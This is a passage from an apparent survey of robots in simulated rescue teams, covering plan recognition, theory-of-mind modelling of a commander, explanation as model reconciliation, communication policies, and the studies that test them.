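Talamadupula and colleagues tested the predictions in simulation. They varied whether the commander knew of one kit or two, which of the five rooms each kit was in, and whether she had to perform triage in room 1, room 5 or both. This gave 90 cases. In each, they compared the predicted kit with the one a rational person would choose.

Sometimes two plans were equally good, and the choice depended on the commander's habit. One person might pick up a kit as early as possible, for example in the room where she starts, and another might wait until she reaches the room where she needs it. The robot predicted all 90 choices correctly for a commander with the early habit, and 80 of 90 (88.9%) for one with the late habit. In the ten misses, the two habits must have led to different kits. The planner favoured the early habit, and the researchers had not established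 why.

They then checked whether the predictions helped the robot avoid taking the commander's kit. Each of these 120 cases had two kits in different rooms, and the commander again started in room 3.

| Robot | Cases without conflict, early habit | Cases without conflict, late habit |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in room 2, does not predict | 55.83% | 47.50% |
| Starts in room 3, does not predict | 25.0% | 33.33% |
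| Starts in room 3, predicts the commander's plan | 100.0% | 91.67% |

The improvement from 25% to 100% is large partly because the starting point was poor. A robot that chose between the two kits at random would avoid a conflict about half the time. The robot in room 3 did worse, presumably because it started beside the commander and tended to choose the same kit. Asking the commander by radio which kit she was taking might also have prevented most of the conflicts, but the researchers did not test this.

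More importantly, the commander was simulated. She was rational by definition, held the beliefs that the robot ascribed to her, and had the same list of actions, so the planner should predict her correctly except when it breaks a tie the wrong way. The results show that the belief software and the planner work together, but not that the robot can predict people. A real commander might take the first kit that comes to mind, as the recognition-primed model suggests, even if another is closer.

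The shared list of actions could also lead to wrong predictions. If the commander can force a locked door but the robot's list doesn't include that action, the robot will predict a detour she has no reason to make. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) covers a related case, in which the observer is unsure of some actions' conditions and effects but the person observed knows them all.

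### Inferring the goal from what the commander does

A colleague's message may leave out part of what the commander wants, so Talamadupula et al. extended their system to plan recognition, which infers a person's goal and next steps from the actions observed so far. In their scenario, a colleague reports the commander's actions to the robot. The robot starts with a set of goals the commander might have and can drop impossible combinations, such as being in two rooms at once.

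To compare the remaining goals, it uses a method from Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). If an action is a sensible step towards a goal, then reaching the goal without that action should cost more. The robot runs the planner twice for each goal, once for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and once for the cheapest plan that does not. It then calculates

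P(observations | goal) = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the cost of reaching the goal without the observed actions minus the cost with them. The constant β sets how strongly people prefer cheap plans. With a high β, the robot expects almost no detours, and with β close to 0, what the person does tells it almost nothing. Ramírez and Geffner define Δ the other way round and reverse the sign in the formula, so the result is the same.

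Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each goal by multiplying it by how likely the goal was beforehand and dividing by the sum of these products over all goals. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, only the first formula matters.

Suppose a corridor runs in a loop that takes ten minutes to walk round. One storeroom is three minutes to the commander's left, and another is three minutes to her right. She wants either a medical kit or a stretcher, and the robot assigns each a probability of 50%. Her map shows the kit in the left storeroom and the stretcher in the right one. The robot sees her walk left for two minutes.

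If she wants the kit, going left takes three minutes and going right takes seven, so Δ = 4. If she wants the stretcher, going right would have taken three minutes, but because she went left first she will need seven in all, whether she turns back or continues round the loop, so Δ = −4. With β = 1, the probability is 0.982 for the kit and 0.018 for the stretcher.

Now suppose that a crew has swapped the kit and the stretcher and told only the robot. The commander still walks left to get the kit. If the robot assumes that her map matches its own, every number in the calculation changes places:

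| Map used in the calculation | Goal | Minutes without going left | Minutes with going left | Δ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's map | Kit | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Commander's map | Stretcher | 3 | 7 | −4 | 0.018 |
| Robot's map | Kit | 3 | 7 | −4 | 0.018 |
| Robot's map | Stretcher | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.982 |

The robot is now 98% sure that she wants the stretcher. It might take the kit to somebody else when it should tell her that the kit has moved. A lower β would make the robot more cautious. With β = 0.1, the probabilities would be 0.599 and 0.401, so its prediction would be less wrong if its assumption were false, but also less useful if the assumption were true.

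Ramírez and Geffner assume that the observer and the person observed both know the full starting situation, which is often untrue during a rescue. With the sets of ascribed beliefs, the robot can avoid this problem by running both plans from the commander's map instead of its own, but it still has to find out what her map shows.

The method also counts only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits what the robot saw, the formula gives a probability of 0.5, although 0.25 would be more reasonable.

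Speed is another difficulty, because the robot has to solve two planning problems for every possible goal. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's tests, the software had to work out which of 20 words someone was spelling with blocks. A planner that found optimal plans took between 20 and 35 minutes on average, depending on how many of the moves it was given. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds, but ranked the true word among the most likely in at most 73% of problems. It did much better in most of the other tests, and computers have improved since 2010. Talamadupula and colleagues used a version of this faster planner and proposed updating the existing plans after each new observation instead of starting again.

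There are two small demonstrations of plan recognition, both reported without success rates. In the first, the robot knows about the commander's new triage task but not about an earlier one in another room. By comparing her possible goals as reports come in, it works out where she is going and changes which kit it will fetch. In the second, the robot knows her goals, but she expects it to bring her a kit without being asked. It notices that her actions aren't getting her closer to a kit and brings her one.

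The second inference is risky because a commander who habitually picks up her kit late, as in the simulations, would look the same for most of her route. She plans to pick one up in the triage room, so she isn't looking for one yet.

### Plans that only make sense to the commander

When a commander walks towards a storeroom that no longer holds what she wants, the robot needs to recognise that her plan is sensible but will fail. *Epistemic Plan Recognition* (Shvo, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a plan ill-formed, meaning that it reaches the goal according to the person's beliefs but not according to the observer's. A plan is incoherent if it doesn't reach the goal according to either set of beliefs.

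In Shvo and colleagues' example, Alice is taking a cake to a party but has the wrong address. An observer who knows about her mistake sees an ill-formed plan. They recommend helping her in this case, and the observer can correct her as soon as she sets off the wrong way. If the observer thinks she has the right address, it cannot make sense of her route, so her plan looks incoherent. They recommend that the observer then improve its own model, for instance by asking her a question.

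The same rule would help the robot in the loop corridor if it had another reason to think the commander wanted the kit, such as an earlier radio message. Her walk to the left would then make no sense given the robot's map, so the robot could try to work out what she expects to find there instead of concluding that she wants the stretcher.

A robot that detects a false belief also has to correct it in a useful way. In an example from the technical appendix to *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (2022), Alice puts a bowl in a kitchen cabinet and leaves. Bob then moves the bowl to another cabinet while a robot called Pepper watches. When Alice returns and takes out a can of soup, Pepper infers that she wants to make soup and will look for the bowl in the first cabinet. It can tell her where the bowl is or move it back.

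The researchers first considered having the robot only remove any disagreement about whether Alice's plans would work. It could have done that by telling her the bowl wasn't in the first cabinet and then moving it somewhere else, because both of them would then have agreed that her plans would fail. So the researchers added a requirement that at least one of her plans must work according to both of them. They staged the robot's handling of objects in the study's videos, for example by putting a phone charger in its hand between shots.

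These methods still require the robot to have a roughly accurate model of how the person reasons. Farrell and Ware (2020), in *Narrative Planning for Belief and Intention Recognition*, infer goals and beliefs without assuming that people act optimally or know everything, and compare the results with people's inferences. This test is more realistic than one using a simulated rational commander, but it measures only whether the software interprets behaviour as an observer would.

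### Volunteers with a robot that plans

Two experiments from the mid-2010s put real people into simulated rescues with robots that could plan. The earlier one, *Plan or not* (2014), tested what a planner adds when the robot has no model of the person.

The 19 volunteers were students, most of whom knew little about robots. Each guided a simulated humanoid robot through an office floor with 16 rooms and had 20 minutes to report the number of casualties in as many rooms as possible. Meanwhile, they had to solve visual puzzles, which stood in for a commander's other work. Some of the doors between rooms would not open. After one minute, the volunteer learned which doors these might be, but the robot did not.

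Both versions of the robot listed the actions it could take next. The version with a planner also highlighted the next step of its plan, and took that step if the volunteer did nothing for ten seconds. The version without a planner waited for an instruction.

Teams with the planning robot reported more rooms, and their volunteers did better on the puzzles. A volunteer guiding the robot without a planner did no better than the planning robot did alone. The planner also reduced the share of their time that volunteers spent on the robot. By a standard measure based on that share, one person could have handled 2.30 planning robots at once, compared with 1.66 robots without a planner.

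However, the volunteers rated their mental workload almost the same with both robots (p = 0.98). They may have used the time they saved to work on puzzles.

The researchers had expected people with the planning robot to lose track of what it was doing, but they found no significant difference in situation awareness. The reported values, F(1,17) = 3.50 and p = 0.67, are inconsistent, because that F value gives a p-value of about 0.08. If the F value is correct, a real difference is quite possible, and the sample may have been too small to confirm it.

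At first the volunteers chose most of the robot's actions themselves. They gradually let it carry out more of its plan, then stepped in more often again as time ran out. In contrast, the operators in the NIFTi tunnel started by letting the robot act autonomously and stopped after about five metres. The simulated robot could do its task and did not have to get past real wreckage, which probably explains much of the difference.

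A model of the volunteer's beliefs could have helped this robot with the doors. When a volunteer rejected the highlighted step and sent the robot another way, it was probably because the door would not open. The robot could have inferred this from the volunteer's choice, without pushing the door.

Only the planning robot could continue without an instruction, so the results reflect its greater autonomy as well as its planner. The researchers acknowledge this flaw in the comparison.

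### Mary fetches the kit unasked

The other experiment gave the robot a limited model of the human. Zhang, Narayanan and colleagues (2015) recruited 16 students for *A Human Factors Analysis of Proactive Support in Human-robot Teaming*. Each student controlled a simulated robot by choosing its actions from a list, and worked with an autonomous robot called Mary. Together they had to find two casualties, one critically and one lightly injured, take each to a medical room, bring a medical kit and perform triage. Only the student's robot could perform triage, which required the student to solve puzzles within two minutes.

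The students could tell Mary their current goal, and Mary would then choose its own tasks to fit. For half of the students, this was the only way Mary could learn the goal. For the others, Mary could also infer it from two security cameras, using the formula from Ramírez and Geffner.

Suppose the student has found the critically injured casualty and is heading to a medical room with them, without telling Mary. When the cameras pick up the student's robot in the hallway, Mary infers where it is going, breaks off its own search and fetches a kit for that room. If the student had found the lightly injured casualty first, Mary would have kept searching for the critical one.

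Teams with the proactive version of Mary finished the whole task significantly faster, and the students told it their goals much less often. They also liked it better and thought the team was more effective. But these teams were not significantly faster at treating the critically injured casualty, which matters most. The researchers suggest that people are good at setting priorities themselves, and that some may not have wanted to trust Mary with the most urgent task.

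The results for workload are unclear. Students with the proactive Mary reported slightly more mental workload, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.404), so it does not confirm Zhang and colleagues' prediction, although they say it does. The same students solved the triage puzzles more accurately, which suggests they had more attention to spare. Their situation awareness was slightly lower, but not significantly. The printed p-value (0.35) again does not match the F value (2.78), which gives about 0.12. With eight people in each group, the study could have missed quite large effects.

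Zhang and colleagues do not report how often Mary inferred the right goal, but they describe behaviour that could mislead it, such as taking kits to the medical rooms before finding anyone, or driving there without any. Only some of this behaviour occurred during the study. The student and Mary also started with the same floor plan and information. An experienced commander with an old map and a radio would have different information and be harder to predict.

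### Robots that share what they know

Robots can also become better teammates by knowing more about each other. Gervits, Thurston and colleagues tested this in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (2020), using a virtual reality spacecraft. A person had to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover announced them. Meanwhile, fuel tubes in three wings of the ship kept getting damaged, and the person had to switch off each damaged tube before one of two robots could repair it.

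All the robots followed the same rules for deciding what to do. In one group, the two robots shared a single store of beliefs, so each always knew where the other was and which tubes it had repaired. In the other group, each robot had its own store and learned about its partner only if the person passed on the information.

The researchers recruited 36 people and analysed the results of 26, with 13 in each group. A run lasted longer if the team kept up with the repairs.

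| Measure | Separate beliefs | Shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of run | 516 seconds | 689 seconds |
| Accuracy on the rover's map | 63% | 81% |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Workload rating | 4.24 | 4.12 |
| Situation awareness rating | 5.73 | 5.59 |

The differences in workload and situation awareness were not significant. Gervits and colleagues had expected this, because people were likely to put any effort they saved into the main task. They also excluded eight people for not following the instructions, judging this by very short runs or a map score of zero. Since run length and map accuracy were also outcomes in the study, it would be good to see the results with those eight included.

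The shared store contained nothing about what the person knew or wanted; the researchers left that for future work. The team improved considerably even though the robots had no theory of mind for their human partner. For a rescue team with several robots, sharing beliefs among the robots may be an easier first step than predicting the commander.

People in the group with separate beliefs could have told each robot what the other was doing, and the experimenters had explained how, but they generally didn't. A busy commander probably won't keep a robot's model of her up to date either, so relying on her for information is risky.

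### When unrequested help becomes a burden

People often like a robot that helps unasked, even if it slows them down. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a coloured tower from memory, either alone, with a robot that helped on request, or with one that brought bricks and pointed out errors unasked. The task took longer with a robot's help, yet 67% preferred the robot that took the initiative and 78% found it the most useful. In a rescue, the lost time would matter more than which robot the commander preferred.

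Help can arrive too early or too often. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), 20 participants showed strong interest in robots that offer help, but nine worried that a robot would respond too quickly and five that it would help continuously. Help can also come too late. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone making an omelette while a robot fetches the eggs. She decides the robot is too slow and gets the eggs herself, when she could have been heating the pan. The robot has guessed her goal correctly, but its trip is wasted.

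The time lost to a wrong guess also matters. Suppose that unrequested help saves the commander three minutes if the robot has guessed her goal correctly and delays her by five if it hasn't, and that reading the robot's message takes half a minute either way. If q is the probability that the guess is right, helping saves 3q − 5(1 − q) − 0.5 minutes on average, so the robot should help only if q is above about 0.69.

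Mary used a threshold of this kind, acting on a goal only if its probability was high enough. A threshold protects the commander when the robot's best guess has a low probability, but not when a false assumption makes that probability high. In the loop corridor, the best guess had a probability of 0.982 with either map, so the robot would have acted both times. With the wrong map, this would have delayed the commander by five and a half minutes. With β = 0.1, the robot would not have acted with either map.

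A robot that holds back can still ask a question or wait for more evidence. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents’ Beliefs* (2023) gives the example of a robot that doesn't know whether someone has decided on coffee or juice. It can wait for the person to pick one up, or ask. Waiting takes none of the person's attention, so it's the better choice if the answer will soon be obvious and the delay does no harm.

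Questions interrupt people too, but a robot can learn when to ask them. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people sorted objects while supervising a robot. They reported less workload when the robot had learned when to call for help than when it used a fixed threshold or never called. Several said the alerts were most useful when they were focused on sorting, though a commander talking to a crew in danger might feel differently.

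Moving equipment can also make the commander's beliefs false. If a robot takes the kit from room 4 to where it expects her to need it, and she misses the message, she will go to room 4 and find no kit.

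## When the robot's plan looks wrong on the commander's map

A rescue robot can choose the best route and still look as if it has made a mistake. Suppose the robot and the commander start with the same map of a damaged building, and the robot finds the shortest corridor blocked by rubble and takes a longer route. The commander's map shows the short corridor open, so the robot seems to her to be wasting time, and she may stop it. If the detour runs through a passage she thinks is on fire, she will probably stop it at once.

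In the medical kit example, the robot predicted what the commander would do by running a planner on the beliefs it attributed to her. A group at Arizona State University has used the same method to predict what the commander expects the robot to do. The robot can then follow the plan she expects, or tell her enough to make its own plan look sensible.

### Two models and an estimate

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from two models of the same task. Each contains a starting situation (such as which corridors are open), a goal, and a list of actions with their conditions, effects and costs. The robot plans with its own model, R. The commander judges the plan by her model, H, which contains her beliefs about the building and what the robot can do. The robot can't see H, so it uses an estimate, Ĥ.

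Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If π doesn't reach the goal in M, its cost there is infinite. The robot's best plan has C(π, R) = C*(R), but it looks wrong to the commander if C(π, H) > C*(H). A plan is explicable if the robot can carry it out and

C(π, H) ≈ C*(H),

which means that on her map it costs about as much as the plan she would have chosen.

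An explanation E is a set of corrections to H, all of them true according to R. It is complete if

C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E),

where H + E is her model after she has accepted the corrections. She can then find no cheaper plan than the robot's. The researchers call this process model reconciliation.

These definitions assume that the commander can work out the best possible plan as well as a planner can, and compares the robot's plan with it. Klein's fire officers rarely compared options. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on this approach, notes that designers could use a more realistic measure of what people expect and keep mostly the same algorithms. Designers would still have to find out what an experienced officer expects.

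Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the robot has the commander's model, so Ĥ and H are the same. They do this to focus on explanations, and acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn the model.

### One message out of three

On a small invented map, a robot has to reach a control room and has found three changes on its way through the building. Rubble in the north corridor slows it down, the ceiling has come down in the south corridor, and a collapsed wall has opened a way through a storeroom.

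| Route to the control room | Commander's map | Robot's map | Commander's map after one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | 4 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Middle corridor | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| South corridor | 9 minutes | Impassable | 9 minutes |
| Storeroom | No way through | 8 minutes | No way through |

The robot should take the middle corridor, but the commander expects it to go north. The simplest way to explain the choice is to report all three changes, which the researchers call a model patch. This explanation is always complete, but in a badly damaged building it could include dozens of changes.

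A plan patch covers only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. Nothing has changed in the middle corridor, so the plan patch is empty and the commander still thinks the robot should have gone north.

A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan the best one on the commander's map. Here the robot only has to tell her that rubble has raised the time for the north corridor to 12 minutes. The middle corridor is then the fastest route on her map, although she is still wrong about the south corridor and the storeroom.

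Several minimal explanations can have the same length. According to the 2020 survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, people value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. A commander, for example, might prefer an explanation about a corridor she plans to use anyway.

### A true fact that spoils an explanation

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the commander learns another true fact. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The human in the example knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm before carrying a block across the room.

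The robot can explain its plan with one correction, that moving requires a tucked arm. Later the human learns that moving also requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso too, so she expects two separate actions, and the robot's plan looks wrong to her again.

A minimally monotonic explanation avoids this. It is the smallest explanation that stays complete no matter what other true corrections the human receives. For Fetch, the explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. On the map above, the message about the north corridor is already monotonic, because neither of the other changes creates a route that takes less than six minutes.

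The robot chooses both kinds of minimal explanation to justify one plan, which is a narrow aim in a rescue. After the single message, the commander may still send a crew through the south corridor, where the ceiling has come down. The robot therefore also needs to check whether a false belief will change any of her orders, as suggested earlier for corrections.

The researchers require every correction to agree with the robot's own model. Without this requirement, the robot could get its plan accepted with a false explanation, for example by reporting a nonexistent fire in the north corridor, which could send a crew the wrong way. The paper raises the possibility of such white lies and the ethical concerns about them.

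### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the software searches through possible versions of the commander's model, starting with her current one and making one correction at a time to bring it closer to the robot's model. It computes the best plan for each version and stops when the robot's plan is as good as the best one. It first tries corrections that concern either the robot's plan or the plan she expects, so on the small map it would try the north corridor before the storeroom.

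The search for a minimally monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting with the robot's model and adding the commander's errors back. It looks for the largest set of errors that can never make the robot's plan look wrong, no matter how many of them she corrects later. The robot's explanation covers all her other errors.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems after randomly deleting conditions and effects from the human's model. In two of the three types of problem, the human's model differed from the robot's in ten ways. Minimally complete explanations needed one to three of these differences, and minimally monotonic ones needed one to five. Plan patches contained four to ten and still weren't guaranteed to be complete. In the third type, which had five differences, minimally complete explanations needed four or five, so they were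 little or no shorter than a full list.

The search can be slow, because *n* differences produce 2ⁿ possible models, and each one is a new planning problem. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Computers are faster now and finding a route is easier than many planning problems, but a robot in a collapsed building could easily find more than ten differences.

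### Taking the slower route to save a message

The robot could also push through the rubble in the north corridor. The commander expects this route, so it is explicable and the robot doesn't have to explain anything, but it takes 12 minutes instead of six.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner choose the plan and the explanation together. It minimises

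|E| + α · (C(π, R) − C*(R)),

where |E| is the number of corrections, the bracket is the extra cost of the plan to the robot, and α sets how much that extra cost matters. The plan must also be the best one on the commander's map after the corrections. On the small map, the middle corridor scores 1 because it needs one message, and the north corridor scores 6α. The robot therefore takes the middle corridor if α is greater than 1/6, which means that a message is worth less than six minutes of its time. A robot with a very poor radio link might reasonably go north.

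In the researchers' rescue example, the robot has to photograph a spot inside a building. The route the commander expects it to take is impassable, so no plan works without a message to the commander. The robot can clear rubble from a corridor, which takes a lot of effort, and send one message saying that the expected route is blocked. Or it can use two passages that the collapse has opened and send three messages.

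The formula includes only the burden on the robot and gives every message the same weight. The researchers point out that some explanations are harder for a person to understand than others. A commander may find one message during a phone call to a hospital harder to take in than three messages ten minutes later.

### When the robot thinks she already knows

All of this depends on Ĥ. Suppose a crew has already reported the rubble in the north corridor by radio, but the commander was talking to somebody else and missed the report. If the robot recorded that everyone on the channel heard it, the corridor takes 12 minutes in Ĥ but still four in H.

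The six-minute route through the middle corridor is the fastest in Ĥ, so the robot's check succeeds, and it concludes that the commander expects this route and that it has nothing to explain. On her actual map, the robot has passed up a four-minute route for no visible reason, so she recalls the robot, which a short message would have prevented. If the recall adds five minutes, as in the first example, the trip takes 11 minutes.

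If the commander next tells the robot to go north, it will assume that she knows about the rubble and has some other reason for the order, such as wanting to see how bad the rubble is. The robot may then spend 12 minutes pushing through it. A better robot would treat the surprising order as evidence that Ĥ was wrong, much as Shvo and colleagues recommend when a person's plan makes no sense.

Searching longer for an explanation would not have helped, since the empty explanation was correct for the commander in the robot's model.

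### People in the robot's place and the commander's

In a 2018 empirical study, also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the approach with people in two mock rescue tasks.

In the first, 22 students played the robot. Each had to explain 12 plans to an imaginary teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's outdated map. Twelve students only had to show that the plan worked and was the best available, and they mostly corrected everything. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

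The second result is weak evidence of how people explain things unprompted, because the instructions nearly defined a minimally complete explanation. It does show that people without special training can find one on a small map. The researchers suggest that the first group corrected everything because there were few differences and no time limit. A commander and a crew in a burning building would have more differences to correct and limited time.

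More students agreed that corrections to the map were necessary than agreed that they were sufficient. Many added written comments. Some compared the plan's efficiency with that of a particular alternative, and some left out facts that the teammate could learn by watching. For instance, a teammate who sees the robot drive through a corridor marked as blocked can work out that it is clear without a message, but only if the commander lets the robot get that far.

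In the second task, 27 people played the commander. They saw a map that might be out of date and a plan from the robot, and had to decide whether the plan was the best possible or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation or skip the map. They earned 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. The researchers also told them they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible.

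Most people who asked for an explanation then gave the answer it supported. On four or five of the 12 maps (the paper gives both numbers), a plan patch could show that the robot's plan worked but not that it was the best. People who received a patch on those maps usually called the plan merely workable. The researchers counted this as correct, although the plan was the best one on the robot's map. This is good evidence that people judge a plan by the map they have, as the theory predicts, even when that map leads them to the wrong conclusion about the robot.

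Another result fits the theory less well. Even when the plan was already the best on their own map, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye. People also seemed to fall into two groups, one much keener on explanations than the other. A robot that learned which group its commander belonged to could adjust α to suit her.

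The study also shows how much it can cost the robot to do what people expect:

| Plan | Average number of corrections | Average cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the commander expects | None | 16 |

The case counts are hard to follow. If 27 people judged 12 maps each, there were 324 plans, but Chakraborti and colleagues report 382 cases that needed an explanation, plus 25 compromises and 40 expected plans.

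Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study. They had only seen plans that worked, so the growth in trust doesn't show that they could have spotted a bad one. They also had nothing else to do and could not stop the robot. Most importantly, the researchers gave each participant the map, so the robot knew exactly what its commander believed. The study therefore tested whether explanations work when Ĥ, the robot's estimate of the commander's beliefs, is right.

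### Messages as steps in the plan

Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, treat sending a message as an action like any other. For each fact *p*, the planner tracks whether *p* is true and, separately, whether the commander believes it, written B(*p*). The robot can take a step only if the step's conditions hold in the building and the commander thinks the step is possible. A message changes what she believes, so the planner can insert one before any step that needs it. The researchers call the results self-explaining plans.

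The robot's physical actions can also change the commander's beliefs. If she thinks a door is locked and watches the robot open it, she learns that it was unlocked, so the robot doesn't need to tell her.

In one example, a robot has to travel across a building. The commander wrongly believes that fire blocks a passage on the robot's best route, so the route looks unsafe to her. She also wrongly believes that a blocked passage near the goal is clear. Each ordinary move adds a penalty of 10 to the robot's plan, going through a door adds 20, and clearing rubble adds 50.

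When a message costs 1, the robot takes its best route and sends two messages, saying that the first passage is clear and the other is blocked. The eight moves and two messages cost 82. When a message costs 100, the same plan would cost 280, so the robot instead goes through a door that the commander believes is locked, which costs about 100. Opening the door corrects that belief, so the robot sends only the message about the blocked passage, for a total of about 200.

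The researchers had ruled out plans that look wasteful to the commander. They then let the robot choose such a plan and accept a penalty for it. The robot chose the same route through the door and sent no message. Whether this is wise depends on the size of the penalty, which should reflect how likely she is to stop the robot.

The commander also has to see the door open to learn that it's unlocked. If the video link fails at that moment, the robot will wrongly record that she knows this, and the error in Ĥ will carry over into its later plans.

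This method can use the shortcuts built into ordinary planning software, so it is often faster than searching through models. It solved all 15 problems in a set about lifts, where the older approach solved one, but on another set it solved five and the older approach solved six. The method assumes that the robot knows everything the commander believes, and that she believes each fact to be either true or false. It therefore cannot represent a commander who isn't sure whether a passage is still open, which must be common an hour after a collapse.

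### Planning for several possible commanders

If the robot isn't sure what the commander knows, it can weigh the time a message takes against the risk of a recall, as in the stairwell example. If a message takes half a minute, and a commander who doesn't know about the rubble always orders a five-minute recall, the robot should stay silent only when it is more than 90% sure that she knows. A radio message that nobody acknowledged hardly justifies that much confidence.

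When more than one fact is uncertain, the robot can consider several versions of the human's model, H, and look for one explanation that works in all of them. Chakraborti and colleagues note that existing planning methods can handle this uncertainty by marking parts of H as possible rather than certain. But as the robot allows for more versions, its explanation may have to grow until it reports nearly every change.

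*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) extends model reconciliation to cases where the robot is uncertain about the human's model, and proposes ways to measure how much an explanation achieves. It still treats the robot's own model as certain. In a smoke-filled corridor, the robot may be unsure whether it is looking at rubble or a parked trolley, so its explanation might replace one of the commander's false beliefs with another.

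The robot could also let the commander question its plan. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a person does this by adding a constraint to the plan. If the commander asks why the robot didn't go north, it makes a new plan that must go north and reports that this would take 12 minutes. The answer is useful whether or not the robot guessed correctly what she knew. But asking takes time, and she may just press the stop button instead.

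Some researchers use language models to judge whether a plan will look sensible to a person, so they don't have to write out the person's mental model by hand.

### Whether to report at all

So far the robot has reported things to justify its route. It also has to decide whether a discovery is worth reporting for the sake of everyone else's plans. Unhelkar and Shah (2016), in *ConTaCT*, propose a rule for this. Each member of a team keeps an estimate of what the others know about the building and what they will therefore do. When it discovers something new, it compares three values:

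- V_keep, the team's expected result if it sticks to its current plan
- V_silent, the expected result if it changes its plan without telling anyone
- V_tell, the expected result if it changes its plan and tells everyone, minus the cost of the message.

The robot chooses the option with the highest value. If options tie, its first preference is to keep its plan, and its second is to change the plan silently. Staying silent also has a downside, because it makes the others' predictions of what the robot will do less accurate.

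Unhelkar and Shah tested the rule in simulated rescues on a grid, where all the rescuers had to reach a person before a deadline. About a fifth of the squares were obstacles, and the rescuers' initial map was wrong about 30% of the squares. The rescuers could see only the squares next to them. Unhelkar and Shah compared the rule with a team that always shared a discovery before using it, and with a team that never communicated.

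| Grid and team | Trials | Success with the rule | Success when sharing before use | Success without messages | Messages with the rule | Messages when sharing before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, two rescuers | 150 | 84% | 86% | 84% | 19 | 134 |
| 10 × 10, five rescuers | 150 | 70% | 78% | 52% | 104 | 300 |
| 25 × 25, five rescuers | 20 | 35% | 40% | 35% | 21 | 53 |

Hardesty (2016) reports in *Enabling human-robot rescue teams* that, in these 320 simulations, extensive communication gave completion rates 2 to 10 percent higher than the version with 60 percent less communication. Whether the reduction is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a failure. In the middle row, the rule led to 196 fewer messages and 12 fewer rescues. Few people would accept that trade-off between computers, which can exchange messages with little effort.

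The rule's messages raised the success rate from 52% to 70% on the middle grid, but on the smallest and largest grids, teams that used the rule succeeded no more often than teams that never communicated.

The argument for sending fewer messages depends on how people respond to them. Shah told Hardesty that the team had not yet tried the method with humans, but that she would bet on a human-robot team failing miserably if the system kept giving the person spurious information. This is plausible, but the simulations can't confirm it because they included no people. Each message also contained the sender's whole map, its location and planned path, and its beliefs about where the others were. Another computer can process all of this at once, but a commander would need something closer to a minimal explanation.

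The rescuers in the simulation also all used the same path-planning software, so they could predict a teammate's route perfectly if they knew its map. A robot can't predict a commander's route perfectly, even if it knows the commander's map. Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020) later addressed communication with a person directly in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*. Their robot's model of the task and the person is partly learned from data and partly written by hand, and the robot remains uncertain about what the person is thinking.

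To use the earlier rule with a commander, a designer would also have to change how the rule calculates the value of silence. If a simulated rescuer changed its route without telling its teammates, they might plan badly, but they could not order it back. On the small map, V_silent would have to include the chance that the commander sees the robot enter the middle corridor and recalls it.

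## Software that predicts and advises rescuers in simulated missions

In most work on planning robots, researchers either simulated the commander or told the robot what she believed. DARPA set software the harder task of using real people's actions to infer what they knew, and later of advising them. According to DARPA's *ASIST*, the Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams programme sought software that could infer its human partners' goals and knowledge, predict what they would need and offer suitable help.

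The programme lasted four years. Arizona State University's ASU News reports that tests with people began in 2020, during the pandemic, so the researchers held them online in the video game Minecraft. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) lists four studies, each with a different version of the test environment. The first three involved rescue missions and the last involved bomb disposal.

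The agents in these studies were software advisors, not robots. From Study 3 on, they sent text messages to teams of three players, none of whom commanded the others. Like a rescue robot, they had to infer what a person believed from what that person had seen and done, predict the next action, and decide whether a message was worth the interruption. But they also received a live record of every player's position, actions and field of view, which no robot in a collapsed building would have, so their scores probably overstate how well a robot would do.

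### One player and two kinds of victim

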